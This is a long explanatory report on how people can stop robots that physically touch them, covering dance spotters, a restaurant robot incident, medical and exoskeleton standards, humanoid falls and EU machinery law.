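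The spotter said "sorry" after stopping the robot. Afterwards, she said she had been unsure whether she had pressed the button properly, but had worried more about shutting down the robot while a dancer was having a great time. The dancer pointed out that someone watching a test has not chosen to take a risk in the way a performer has. Benford and colleagues conclude that spotters must be able to tell a risk that a dancer is performing from one the dancer doesn't know about.

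The team also discussed whether an expert in dance or an expert in robotics should hold the button. During the improvisation, the spotter needed to know the Responder's style of dancing, but during the test, someone who knew what the recording should look like might have noticed the mistake earlier. The person running the software was visibly alarmed nine seconds before the spotter pressed the button, so a second button at the computer might have stopped the arm sooner.

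If two people hold stop buttons, each may wait for the other to press. It would be simpler to agree that the spotter presses the button whenever the dancer says "stop", without judging whether the dancer is right. The reclining dancer only glanced at the spotter, who had to work out what the glance meant.

### The dancing robot at Haidilao

In early 2026, a humanoid robot dancing for diners at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, started knocking dishes and chopsticks off a table. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) reports that this happened a few weeks before a video of it spread in mid-March. An employee grabbed the robot from behind while trying to open its control app. Two colleagues came to help, and all three had to keep ducking its sauce-covered hands.

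The restaurant company told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026). The company said the movements were preprogrammed and that staff had brought the robot closer to a table than usual at a guest's request. According to SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026), the company also called the robot part of a "pilot set-up" and said the limited space had affected its movement.

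An employee told the Mercury News that somebody had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space", according to The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos*. The employee blamed human error and said the damage amounted to a few spilled sauces.

KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes the robot marching on the spot while staff held it. They eventually switched it off, and it froze in the middle of a dance move. The diner who filmed it wrote "Three people couldn't hold it back!", but later said the robot had been too close to the table and did not seem to be hitting it on purpose.

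None of these accounts establishes whether the robot had a physical stop button. Boran leaves the question open in *The robot didn't go rogue*. According to eWeek, NBC's technology analyst thought there had to be a kill switch that the staff couldn't use at the time. The American Bazaar writes that the robot appears to be an AgiBot X2, and that the staff may not have known how to operate its kill switch if it had one.

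If the robot in the restaurant was an X2, its emergency stop was on a handheld remote control that resembles a games controller. In its user guide, AgiBot tells operators to press L1, R1 and Create at the same time. All the joints then go limp and the robot collapses. The restaurant robot froze mid-dance instead, so the staff probably stopped it some other way, or it was a different model.

ISO requires that a single human action be able to trigger an emergency stop. Pressing three buttons together might technically count as one action, but someone who had never read the guide would be very unlikely to guess the combination. The phone was not a good alternative, because an app is a weak way to stop a robot even for someone with both hands free.

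AgiBot also tells operators to avoid cramped or crowded places, to keep people at least a metre away and never to intervene by hand while the robot is moving. The last rule makes sense for a machine with swinging arms. But the three employees broke it, putting themselves in contact with the robot, because they knew no better way to stop it.

The restaurant staff knew the robot should stop but struggled to stop it, whereas the dance spotters had a button under one hand and did not know whether to press it. If the company is right that nothing malfunctioned, a good manual stop is even more necessary, because a fault-detecting sensor would have found no fault.

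Boran argues that stopping a robot has to be obvious, immediate and practised. For a restaurant, this could mean that one trained employee stands beside the robot with the remote control for the whole dance and does nothing else. That employee would also need to keep the robot away from the tables, because an X2 that collapsed onto a pot of boiling broth could do more harm than one that kept dancing.

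### Patients who are asleep or strapped in

A surgical patient often cannot use a stop. IEC 80601-2-77, the standard for robotic surgical equipment, defines surgery as a procedure that usually requires regional or general anaesthesia or deep sedation (IEC, 2019). A patient under general anaesthesia cannot notice or report a problem. With regional anaesthesia, the patient may be awake and able to say "stop", but cannot feel what the robot is doing to the numbed part of the body.

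The surgeon is therefore the patient's main proxy. According to the IEC, the surgeon always controls or supervises the equipment to some degree. Regulators objected to the word "robot" in the standard because it suggested that the machine performed the operation.

A spotter at a dance workshop only has to watch, but a surgeon may also be steering the instruments, often from a console that shows the inside of the patient's body. An assistant at the operating table may be the first to see a robot arm pressing against the patient's leg, which is a good reason to have a stop control at the table too. The free part of the standard doesn't specify who must have one, since the detailed clauses on mechanical hazards are in the paid text.

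The free part defines a "protective stop" for surgery, and the definition is broader than the industrial one. A person or the software can trigger the stop, which halts the motion but leaves the system able to help the team resume the operation. It can also switch off the energy going to an instrument. An annex in the paid text compares it with an emergency stop. The difference between the two matters when an instrument is inside someone, because the surgeon may need the robot's help to take it out. Whoever presses a stop during surgery therefore has to know which type it is.

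Rehabilitation patients are usually awake and can feel the robot. IEC 80601-2-78, as described by IEC (2024), covers medical robots that physically interact with people with an impairment to help them move. One example is a walking trainer that straps a patient's legs to motorised supports. The patient may know exactly when the movement hurts but may be unable to reach a stop button or get out of the straps.

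The contents list in IEC (2024) includes one diagram in which the patient and the robot share control, and another in which an operator, typically a therapist, shares it too. But a patient can share control of a movement without having the authority to stop it. A robot might adjust each step to the patient's effort and still keep walking when the patient wants to rest. The clauses that would show who must be able to stop the robot are again in the paid text.

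According to the iTeh Standards catalogue summary *IEC 80601-2-78:2019/AMD1:2024* (2024), a recent amendment emphasises testing whether operators are aware enough of the situation to avoid mistakes. The table of contents also lists a diagram of the engineer Mica Endsley's well-known model of situation awareness, in which a person has to perceive what is happening, understand what it means and predict what will happen next.

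A therapist might see a patient's leg stiffen, recognise a muscle spasm and realise that the next step will strain the knee. But a therapist who is looking at a screen can miss the stiffening, and one who sees it can mistake it for effort. Rehabilitation is often uncomfortable even when it is going well, so a grimace, like a dancer's risky move, may not mean that something is wrong. The patient and therapist should agree beforehand that "stop" always means stop, even when the therapist would normally encourage the patient to keep going.

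These rules may change. ISO's *IEC/DIS 80601-2-77* is a draft second edition of the surgical standard, and EVS, Estonia's standards body, lists a European draft of the rehabilitation standard, *prEN IEC 80601-2-78:2026*.

### Stopping a robot from somewhere else

A remote operator can see the robot only through its cameras, with a delay. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the best remotely operated systems, which won a contest with a $10 million prize purse in 2022. The robot weighs about 140 kilograms and has two arms of the same make as those in the dance workshops. Its operator wears a virtual reality headset and controls the arms through an exoskeleton, which transmits some of the forces at the robot's hands back to the operator. The operator can use the robot to shake someone's hand or hug them from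 another room.

There are two kinds of stop at each end:

| | Software stop | Hardware stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator's station** | The exoskeleton's arms hold their position, and helpers can move them by hand | Power to both arms is off, and brakes hold the joints |
| **Robot** | The arms and head hold their position, and the wheels lose power so that someone can push the robot away | The battery is disconnected, and everything shuts down, including the computer |

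The robot's software stop is on a wireless handset, and its hardware stop is on the robot itself. When somebody presses a stop at the robot's end, the operator's view turns red and lights under the robot show bystanders that it has stopped. The red view helps keep the operator from mistaking the frozen arms for a technical fault and trying to restart them.

The operator is also in contact with a machine. With both hands in the exoskeleton and a headset over the eyes, the operator would have trouble finding a button on a table. Lenz and colleagues had a support crew who monitored both the operator's end and the robot's end and could abort a run if it endangered someone.

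The delay between the operator's movement and the robot's visible response was up to 200 milliseconds. An arm moving at 250 millimetres a second travels 5 centimetres in that time. The operator's reaction time may bring the total to 10 centimetres before the arm starts to brake. Lenz and colleagues assumed fairly short distances between the operator and the robot, so the delay could be longer for an operator in another country. During a one-second delay, the arm would travel 25 centimetres.

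The headset partly hides the delay. Its software adjusts the picture immediately when the operator's head turns, though the robot's camera takes about 200 milliseconds to catch up. This prevents motion sickness but can make the view feel more up to date than it is, so an operator looking straight at someone's hand could still be seeing where it was a moment ago.

Limited camera views can cause longer delays. The main cameras cover about 160 degrees, but the operator sees little to the sides and behind the robot. Two extra cameras provide a view from above, like a car's parking display. The software draws this view as if everything were flat on the floor, so a bystander's feet appear in the right place but their body may look distorted. The operator can use this view to avoid driving into someone, but not to judge whether the robot's elbow is pressing against their chest.

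Touch gives the operator some of the missing information. The exoskeleton transmits forces at the wrists and fingers, so the operator can feel a handshake but may not feel contact farther up the arm. Torque sensors in the joints can also stop an arm automatically if it behaves unexpectedly.

The same problems would arise if a company's employees remotely steered a humanoid in someone's home, and nobody from the company would be beside it. AgiBot sells an optional remote operation module for the X2 Ultra, a version of the X2 with more sensors and joints. It tells developers that remote operators need live monitoring equipment to fully understand the robot and its surroundings. Even the operators of the prize-winning robot did not have a full view.

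Suppose an employee of such a company is remotely operating a humanoid to help a resident into a coat. The resident feels the sleeve twisting their arm and says "stop". The employee has to hear this over the connection, decide that it is meant for the robot and send the command. The resident could stop the robot much faster with a button on its body or on a wristband, and that button would still work if the connection failed. The employee's stop is still useful if the resident faints or cannot press the button.

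The resident should also control the reset. Otherwise, an employee who mistakes the stop for a technical fault could restart the robot against the resident's wishes.

More cameras would make the remote employee a better proxy, but to see every point of contact while a robot is washing or dressing someone, the employee has to see that person undressed. Many people would reasonably refuse. They would then need a stop of their own, or a proxy in the room whom they trust.

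### What a proxy needs

A proxy must be able to see the contact, and the dance workshops were right to give each robot its own spotter. Someone who is also steering the robot, serving guests or reading a screen will eventually look away. The proxy's position also matters, because a carer standing behind a wheelchair can see the robot's arm but not the user's face. Before a session, the proxy could ask someone to move the switched-off arm to each place where it will touch the person, and check that each point of contact is visible.

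Knowing what the person wants is harder. A brush against the back can be part of a dance for one person and an assault for another. The proxy should ask beforehand which contact is welcome, where it would hurt and what signal will mean stop. People can change their minds, so the person's latest signal should count for more than the earlier agreement. The proxy should always stop the robot when the person asks, and should not treat a request to carry on as decisive if the proxy can see a danger that the person cannot.

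This last exception is easy to abuse. Benford and colleagues deliberately avoided overprotecting the disabled dancers, and treated them as skilled professionals learning to use new equipment. If a proxy stops the robot more readily for a disabled dancer than for anyone else taking the same risk, the proxy is making decisions that the dancer is entitled to make.

Practice would have helped the spotter who was unsure whether she had pressed the button properly. She suggested herself that a person needs to get the feel of the button beforehand. Proxies should practise on the robot they will be watching, with nobody in contact with it, until they know how hard to press and how far the arm moves afterwards. Some drills should come as a surprise, as a real fault would. Restaurant staff could rehearse a three-button combination in a few minutes, but would have to repeat it often enough to remember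 it in a panic.

One of the dancers realised that they had not known what being hit by the robot would feel like, which made the consequences hard to judge. Benford and colleagues recommend letting people experience this directly, within safe limits. Someone who has felt a gentle bump can better tell the proxy how much contact is acceptable.

Finally, a proxy should not suffer for pressing. Let p be the chance that the robot is about to hurt someone, L the harm if nobody stops it and C the cost of a needless stop. If pressing would prevent the harm, the proxy should press when

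p > C / (C + L)

Suppose the harm is 50 times as bad as a needless stop. The proxy should then press as soon as the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. At that threshold, most presses could be unnecessary even if the proxy is doing the job well. Now suppose the proxy expects to be embarrassed or told off, which makes a needless stop feel ten times as bad. The threshold rises to 10 in 60, or about 17%, and the proxy waits much longer.

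The spotter's "sorry" suggests that people can feel bad about stopping a robot even on a friendly team. An employer can make this much worse. A remote worker whose pay depends on finished chores has a reason to let the robot continue, as does a therapist with a full waiting room. Employers should therefore not count needless stops against anyone, and should make restarting quick so that each stop wastes little time.

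They cannot reduce C to zero when the stop itself may injure someone. If pressing the button would make the robot drop a patient, C includes the harm from the fall, and a proxy who presses it at the first doubt may do more harm than the robot would have.

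## When stopping leaves a person trapped, dropped or under a falling robot

A stop control that ends a robot's movement can work as its designers intended and still leave a person in danger. Someone whose hand is caught under the robot's arm needs the arm to move away, someone hanging in a lifting robot needs it to lower them, and someone standing beside a walking robot needs it to stay upright.

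### How a stopped arm keeps hold of someone

Most robot arms have brakes in their joints. An electromagnet holds each brake open against a spring, so the brakes close whenever the power goes off. This keeps the arm from sagging onto a worker during a power cut. But if the arm is pressing a hand against a table when the brakes close, it locks with the hand still underneath.

A robot arm can keep a person trapped after any of the three categories of stop. The brakes hold the arm in place after a category 0 or category 1 stop, and the motors hold it after a category 2 stop.

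The arm would not have to move far to relieve the pressure. In ISO's spring model of the body, a force of 140 newtons compresses a hand by 1.9 millimetres and a chest by 5.6 millimetres. If the arm and the table were perfectly rigid, backing off by that distance would remove all the force. A real arm bends slightly, so it has to back off further to straighten and release the pressure. The person then needs a few more centimetres to get out.

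One way to free the person is to release a brake by hand, with a lever or button. The joint can then turn under the arm's own weight, which is dangerous if the arm is above the person. Suppose a UR10e, with its 30 kilograms of moving parts, is stretched out horizontally with a hand trapped under its tip. If its weight were evenly spread, releasing the shoulder brake would put half of that weight on the hand, or 15 × 9.81 = 147 newtons, slightly above ISO's limit for a trapped hand. A real arm is heavier near its base, so the load would be smaller, but a rescuer should still support the arm before releasing the brake.

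A rescuer can also push the unpowered arm away by hand, against the friction in its gears. If a joint resists with 50 newton-metres of torque, moving the arm takes 50 newtons of force one metre from the joint but 250 newtons at 20 centimetres. Trapped people cannot choose where to push, so those caught close to a joint must push hardest.

While the power is on, the controller can reverse the arm along the path it just travelled. This is usually the safest direction because that space was clear a moment ago, although the person may have moved into it while struggling. If a controller fault caused the entrapment, the reversal may go wrong too.

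The last option is a compliant mode, in which the motors support the arm's weight but otherwise yield, so the person can push the arm aside. This works only if the controller is set for the right weight. If it is still set for a 5-kilogram tool that the robot has just dropped, the motors push up with 49 newtons too much force and the arm rises by itself.

A robot needs motor power to reverse or yield, and an emergency stop normally cuts that power. A trapped worker who presses the button may therefore lose the two easiest ways out until somebody resets the stop.

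### A worker pinned against a safety post

On 21 July 1984, a robot in an American die-casting plant pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel post. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, describes the accident. The robot, a hydraulic Unimate, took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a cooling tank and put them into a press. The operator had 15 years' experience in die casting and had finished a course on the robot three weeks earlier. He had climbed over the safety rail or walked through a gap in it, perhaps to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air gun.

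The robot stalled when it met the operator's body but kept pressing on his chest. A worker at the next station could not see him and heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. Colleagues tried to move the robot with its teach pendant and gave up. Somebody fetched a pendant from another robot, and the director of manufacturing used it to free the operator and then began CPR. The operator died five days later from brain tissue death.

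The robot was no longer moving when his colleague found him, so a rule that robots must halt on contact would not have been enough. He had no visible crushing injuries, and X-rays showed no damage to his bones or internal organs. Although there was no autopsy, these findings suggest the lasting pressure did more harm than the impact.

NIOSH does not record what was wrong with the first pendant or whether anybody pressed an emergency stop. Even a working pendant is a poor rescue tool, because the rescuer has to pick the right joint and direction, and a mistake can make the robot press harder on the person.

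NIOSH concluded that the operator's behaviour may have been the major factor. Its recommendations cover fences, training and supervision, and include a warning that free-standing posts, meant to limit the swing of a runaway arm, can create places where a robot traps someone. None of the recommendations covers how to free a trapped person. The employer put up a fence that closed the gaps, which is probably the best measure for a robot that should work alone but doesn't help when a robot's job is to touch people.

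Modern force-limited arms press much less hard than this one did, but pressure on the chest can stop someone breathing, and brain damage begins within minutes. The first person to arrive therefore has to be able to use the release control without a password or any knowledge of the robot's joints. If the user lives alone, help may not arrive, so a home robot should back off by itself when it detects that it has been pressing on something for longer than its task requires.

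### When the robot is holding someone up

A robot that lifts a patient out of bed in a sling needs brakes or self-locking gears, like the stand-up robot described earlier. If a stop cut the power and nothing else held the load, a patient 40 centimetres above the mattress would hit it at √(2 × 9.81 × 0.4) = 2.8 metres a second. Brakes or self-locking gears prevent this fall, but a stop then leaves the patient hanging.

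A patient left hanging when the robot stops is safe for a while, but the straps dig in, and the patient may have wanted the robot to stop because they felt ill. Lowering them is usually better. This needs no motor power, because gravity pulls the patient down and a valve or friction brake only has to limit the speed. At 5 centimetres a second, a patient hanging 40 centimetres above the mattress would reach it in eight seconds. Many ordinary patient hoists have a manual control that lowers the patient without power.

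The robot should not lower a patient who is halfway between the bed and a wheelchair, with only the floor below. It should hold the patient until a caregiver decides whether to finish the transfer or go back. Lowering is also wrong if the patient's arm is caught between the sling bar and the bed frame. A caregiver can see which situation applies, but a simple lowering valve lowers the patient in all of them.

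### Halfway through a step in an exoskeleton

Whether a powered exoskeleton is safe to switch off depends on whether the wearer can stand without its help. A warehouse worker whose exoskeleton takes some of the strain off the legs can still stand when the motors switch off. A wearer with paralysed legs depends on the motors to keep the knees straight. If the knees give way completely, the hips drop half a metre in about 0.32 seconds. A therapist needs around 0.2 seconds just to react, which leaves about 0.12 seconds to catch the wearer.

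Locking the joints keeps the knees from buckling, but it can tip the wearer over. Someone in the middle of a step is moving forwards with one foot in the air. Engineers use a simple formula to estimate where the next foot must land for a walker to come to rest:

d = v × √(h / g)

Here d is the distance in front of the body's centre of mass, v is the walking speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²). With the centre of mass one metre up, a person walking slowly at 0.3 metres a second needs support about 10 centimetres ahead, and the front of the standing foot may already reach that far. At one metre a second the distance is 32 centimetres, so a wearer whose exoskeleton freezes with one leg in the air will fall forwards unless crutches or a therapist prevent it.

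At that speed, the exoskeleton should finish the step and lock its joints only when both feet are on the floor. But if a motor is itself the danger, for example because it is forcing a leg against a muscle spasm, it has to stop pushing immediately. A joint that resists movement even without power, as a door closer does, would let the wearer sink slowly, though someone would have to keep them from tipping sideways.

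### Why a walking robot cannot simply lose power

Stopping a two-legged robot can also make it fall. According to MIT Technology Review, a study group on humanoids at the IEEE, an engineering association, identified tipping over as their main safety problem.

Ding and colleagues call the problem the "fail-passive gap". Machinery standards assume that a machine is safe without power, but a walking humanoid falls over when it loses power. Its safe state is standing still in balance, which requires its sensors, motors and software to keep working.

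A falling humanoid puts anyone underneath in serious danger. If a rigid pole 1.3 metres tall topples over, its tip hits the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.3) = 6.2 metres a second, about 25 times the "reduced speed" limit for industrial robots. A humanoid's speed will vary because it bends as it falls and its motors may resist.

Ding and colleagues built the test cell described earlier to find out where the gap lies. Its robot is a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. The light curtain, emergency stop and safety controller around it are certified, so engineers can calculate how often they will fail. In the Siemens reference circuit, the last link is the pair of contactors that cuts the motor power, whereas in this cell it is a wireless message to the robot's computer, followed by balancing software that brings the robot to a stand. Nobody has a failure rate for that link, so the whole system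 has no performance level.

The mechanical stop takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, depending partly on where the robot is in its stride. It can brake quickly with both feet down, but on one leg it generally has to complete the step first. Braking harder can throw the robot off balance, so it is not necessarily safer.

The robot may also be walking towards the person. If it approaches the light curtain at 0.5 metres a second while someone walks in at 1.6, the gap between them shrinks by 2.3 metres in the worst-case response time of 1.1 seconds, compared with the 1.76 metres calculated earlier for the person alone. Ding and colleagues limit this risk by restricting where and how fast the robot walks.

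The G1 stayed upright in all 12 of the signal-loss trials described earlier. This is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. Ding and colleagues do not report in how many trials the robot was on one leg when the signal was lost. They also planned trials in which somebody enters the cell or presses the emergency stop while the robot is walking or handling a cube, but have so far reported outcomes only for signal loss.

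They do not claim performance level e for the complete humanoid, a failure rate for the robot's part of the stop, or a certified safety distance. They say the halt "tentatively" resembles a category 1 stop, but they have not verified whether the robot cuts its motor power afterwards. If the power stays on to keep the robot standing, the halt looks more like category 2, which ISO 13850 does not accept as an emergency stop.

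The danger also continues after the robot has stopped. A braked arm needs no power or computation to stay in place, but a standing humanoid can fall a minute later if its software crashes. Until someone can quantify that risk, Ding and colleagues recommend treating a balance failure as a fall hazard that needs physical protection.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

A humanoid robot can stop safely only from some positions. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) define how "stoppable" a robot is at a given moment as the probability that a stop triggered then would bring it to a stable standing pose within a time limit, without it falling, hitting anything or straining a joint.

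Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate that probability. They recorded a G1's state while it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and released it. They then replayed selected moments in a simulator, triggered the stop at each one, noted whether it succeeded and trained the network on the results. A robot could use the network to stop before it reaches a position from which it can no longer stop safely.

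The riskiest moments came when the robot was picking the object up or putting it down, even though its legs were usually still. The stop routine moves the arms to a standard position beside the body without information about what is around them, so the arms hit the equipment. This would be a serious problem if a humanoid were dressing someone, because pressing stop would make its arms move. A humanoid that touches people needs a stop routine that uses the legs to balance and keeps the arms where they are.

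In five new runs on the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments but raised a false alarm at 30.0% of the safe ones. In simulation, a grippier floor cut the share of unsafe moments it recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped when its feet could not slide. A network trained for a factory floor might therefore do worse on carpet.

Sun and colleagues argue that a network tuned to recognise more than 99% of unsafe moments would meet SIL 2, a reliability grade roughly equivalent to performance level d. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Sun study, say that a monitor trained on data does not by itself provide a certifiable argument. Their view is more convincing. For a function in continuous use, SIL 2 means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, including failures caused by computer faults. The share of simulated moments that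 a network classifies correctly does not measure that rate. Tuning the network so strictly was also impractical, because when it recognised 99.4% of unsafe moments, it accepted only 62% of safe ones.

If an upright stop is going to fail, the robot needs an alternative. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), Long, Abbeel and colleagues tested software that chooses between an upright stop and a damped fall, in which the joints resist movement so that the robot does not just drop. One neural network estimates the chance that an upright stop will succeed, and another estimates how close the robot is to falling. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable for the last tenth of a second. The networks run continuously, so this check does not delay the stop.

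In simulation, the upright stop succeeded from 96.4% of almost 180,000 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement, but it became unreliable at around 2 to 3 metres a second. The formula for the exoskeleton is consistent with this. At 2.5 metres a second, a robot with its centre of mass 0.7 metres up would have to put its foot 67 centimetres ahead, which is a very long step for a machine the size of a G1.

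A separate test checked how well the software chose between stopping upright and a damped fall. Of 16,161 simulated upright stops, 797 would have failed, and the software wrongly approved only 31 of these. But it chose the damped fall in 1,491 cases in which the robot could have stopped upright, so about two-thirds of the falls were unnecessary.

That trade-off is reasonable if the floor is empty, because the fall is gentler than one after a failed attempt to stay standing. It is much less reasonable if a person is at the robot's feet. The software uses the robot's tilt, rotation and joint positions but has no information about where people are, so it could make the robot fall onto someone unnecessarily.

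Long and colleagues also tried the upright stop on a real G1, with 30 attempts for each of five movements. It failed one to three times in each of the three easiest movements and 28 times in the hardest.

### A robot that kneels when people approach

Agility Robotics, the American maker of a humanoid called Digit, encountered the fail-passive gap in its own robots. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell over if communication with the robot failed.

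Agility next put a safety controller on the robot itself, added a category 1 stop and gave customers' staff a pendant to intervene with. When someone presses the emergency stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling, according to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility still kept these robots behind barriers.

Its newest model, Digit 5, is meant to work without them. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot detects people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

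Kneeling is sensible because a robot that is already low has less distance to fall and, if it rests stably on the ground, no longer has to balance. Its power can then go off without toppling it, as the machinery standards assume. The robot has to get down in time, so it reacts to people before they reach it.

Agility wants Digit to share a space with people "at a safe distance", so kneeling is not a solution for robots that touch people. A humanoid that knelt while holding someone could pull them down, and one that knelt too close to someone could trap their feet. Claims Journal notes that legged robots are less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled ones. A wide wheeled base that stays upright without power is probably better for a care robot, unless it has to climb stairs.

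### A standard for robots that balance

No published ISO safety standard deals specifically with industrial robots that balance. In the proposal for a new standard, ISO points out that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot's mobility and that ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. Agility suggested the new standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

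ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, which the committee's members review before ISO puts a later draft to a wider vote. A second part, on installing such robots for particular jobs, is to follow.

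The new standard will not cover most of the people in this section. ISO excludes robots that people ride or wear, robots that a person steers continuously, and any use outside workplaces with restricted public access. The standard will therefore not cover an exoskeleton or a humanoid that helps someone out of a chair at home.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology. China may move faster. In December 2026, China's industry ministry opened a consultation on plans for nine compulsory national standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). Another of the nine, on ethical design, would require the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact.

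### Can one red button express the choice?

The right command depends on what the robot is doing to the person at that moment.

| Situation | What the person needs | What a plain halt does |
|---|---|---|
| An arm has trapped a hand or chest | Release, by backing off or yielding | Keeps the person trapped |
| A lifting robot holds someone above a bed | A slow descent | Leaves the person hanging |
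| A lifting robot holds someone over the floor | A hold, then a completed or reversed transfer | Helps at first, then leaves the person hanging |
| An exoskeleton is in the middle of a fast step | A completed step, then a halt | May tip the wearer over |
| An exoskeleton is forcing a joint | An immediate end to the force, without a limp joint | Helps, if the joint still resists bending |
| A humanoid is walking towards someone | A balanced stop, then a retreat | Topples the robot if the power goes off |
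| A humanoid is holding someone | Balanced legs, still arms, then a gentle release | May hurt the person if the stop routine moves the arms |

An emergency stop button sends only one signal, and ISO 13850 requires that people can press it without thinking about the consequences. Someone in a panic cannot be expected to choose among seven responses, so the designer or the robot has to choose.

If a machine does only one job, its designer can decide in advance what the stop button should do. On a patient hoist, the button can always make the machine hold its position. This decision is harder for a general-purpose robot, which might be lifting a person at one time and wiping a table at another.

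Letting the robot choose how to respond to an emergency stop is more flexible, as Long and colleagues' software shows. But the response then depends on networks that nobody can yet certify, and the person pressing the button cannot predict it. If faulty perception caused the emergency, the robot may choose its response using the same faulty information.

A better arrangement would have two controls. The red button would stop the robot without ever dropping anyone, by applying the brakes, holding the load and, on a humanoid, keeping the legs balancing. A second control beside it would release the person by opening a gripper, backing an arm off by a few centimetres or lowering a sling. It would have a different shape so that people could tell the two apart by touch. Each control has to be safe to press by mistake, so the second one should not open a gripper that is supporting someone's weight.

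The release also has to work while the emergency stop is still latched, because a trapped person should not have to reset the robot first. Gravity can lower a hoist, and a spring can open a gripper. A robot arm would need a separate, low-force way to move, and its designers would have to show that using it could not restart the task.

For someone who can operate only one switch, a short press could stop the robot, and pressing again and holding could make it slowly release them. If the release began to hurt, they could stop it immediately by letting go.

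## What the law says about who must be able to stop a robot

European law may already require something like a release control. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an emergency stop to trigger protective movements, or let someone trigger them, where necessary. Backing a robot arm away from a trapped hand could be one such movement. The Regulation is much less specific about who must be able to reach the control, and so are the rules in China and the United States.

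### Who the EU's emergency stop is for

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Dealers can keep selling robots that manufacturers put on the market under the Directive before then. The EU amended the Regulation in July 2026 but did not change that date. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), machine tool makers and others asked to delay only the cybersecurity requirements.

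The Regulation hardly changes the main rule, which is that most machines must have at least one emergency stop that is clearly visible and quickly accessible. It doesn't specify who must have quick access. The Regulation distinguishes an "operator", who operates, adjusts, cleans or repairs the machine, from an "exposed person", anyone wholly or partly in the danger zone. Someone a robot is feeding is certainly an exposed person, but is an operator only if they also control it.

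The duty to allow for people's size, strength and stamina covers only operators, so a manufacturer could meet it by designing the stop button for a nurse's hand, even if the patient could not press it.

The risk assessment gives the patient a better argument. Manufacturers have to consider the risk to everyone exposed during foreseeable use, and the emergency stop has to let people avert danger. If a robot is meant to feed someone who is alone in the room, a button that only a carer could press does not do that. But this is an inference from general duties, and a manufacturer can reply that the instructions require a carer to be present.

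The law protects factory workers more clearly, because it requires every workstation to have a control that stops whatever is dangerous there. This requirement would help the worker whose hand was pinned at the pump bench, but not someone in bed.

The Regulation limits the emergency-stop requirement in ways that affect robots that touch people:

- As under the Directive, a machine does not need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. The maker of a walking robot that cannot halt any faster than it does in a normal stop might rely on this, but would still have to provide the normal stop.
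- Portable machines that people hold or guide by hand are still exempt too, but in general they must not keep running after the user lets go.
- The rules on stop controls do not apply to a mobile machine's travelling function, which has separate rules on braking. These give the driver a way to stop. An autonomous machine may have no driver, so it must work in an enclosed area, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both.

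The travelling exception is the most worrying of these. A wheeled home robot with an arm needs an emergency stop for the arm, but the Regulation does not expressly require one that stops the wheels if the robot drives into someone. Most manufacturers will presumably fit a single button that stops everything, since it would be hard to defend one that stopped the arm while the wheels kept pushing.

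The Regulation excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories and machines intended to move performers, so a robot that lifts a dancer on stage may not need an emergency stop under this law. It also excludes household appliances covered by certain other EU laws on electrical and radio equipment. A robot that mainly cleans floors might count as such an appliance, but one that helps people out of bed probably would not.

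### When the user must have the control

The chapter on lifting people does give control to the person in contact with the machine. As a general rule, people in the "carrier", the part that supports them, must be able to control its movement up and down. Their control normally has to be hold-to-run, and it overrides every other control of the same movement except an emergency stop. So if a robot lifts someone in a sling, a carer at another panel should not be able to overrule that person while they are using the control. It is less clear whether the carer may continue the lift once the person lets go.

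The rule does not apply where safety requires a different solution. A manufacturer could rely on this exception for a paralysed user who cannot hold a switch, or for a confused user who might lower themselves between the bed and the wheelchair. Many people who need lifting are paralysed or confused, so the exception could matter more than the rule in care.

Patient lifts are often medical devices, but they may still have to meet the EU's machinery requirements. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a device that is also a machine must meet those requirements wherever they are more specific than the regulation's own.

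A driver who walks with a self-propelled machine also gets direct control of it. The machine may move only while the driver keeps operating the control, and its speed must suit someone on foot. This rule fits a pallet truck and would also suit a powered walking aid, whose user would be the driver.

### Remote supervisors and learning machines

An autonomous mobile machine may have a remote supervisor instead of a driver. Where relevant, the Regulation requires a supervisory function that lets this person only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time but must receive alerts about danger. The machine must not operate when the function is inactive.

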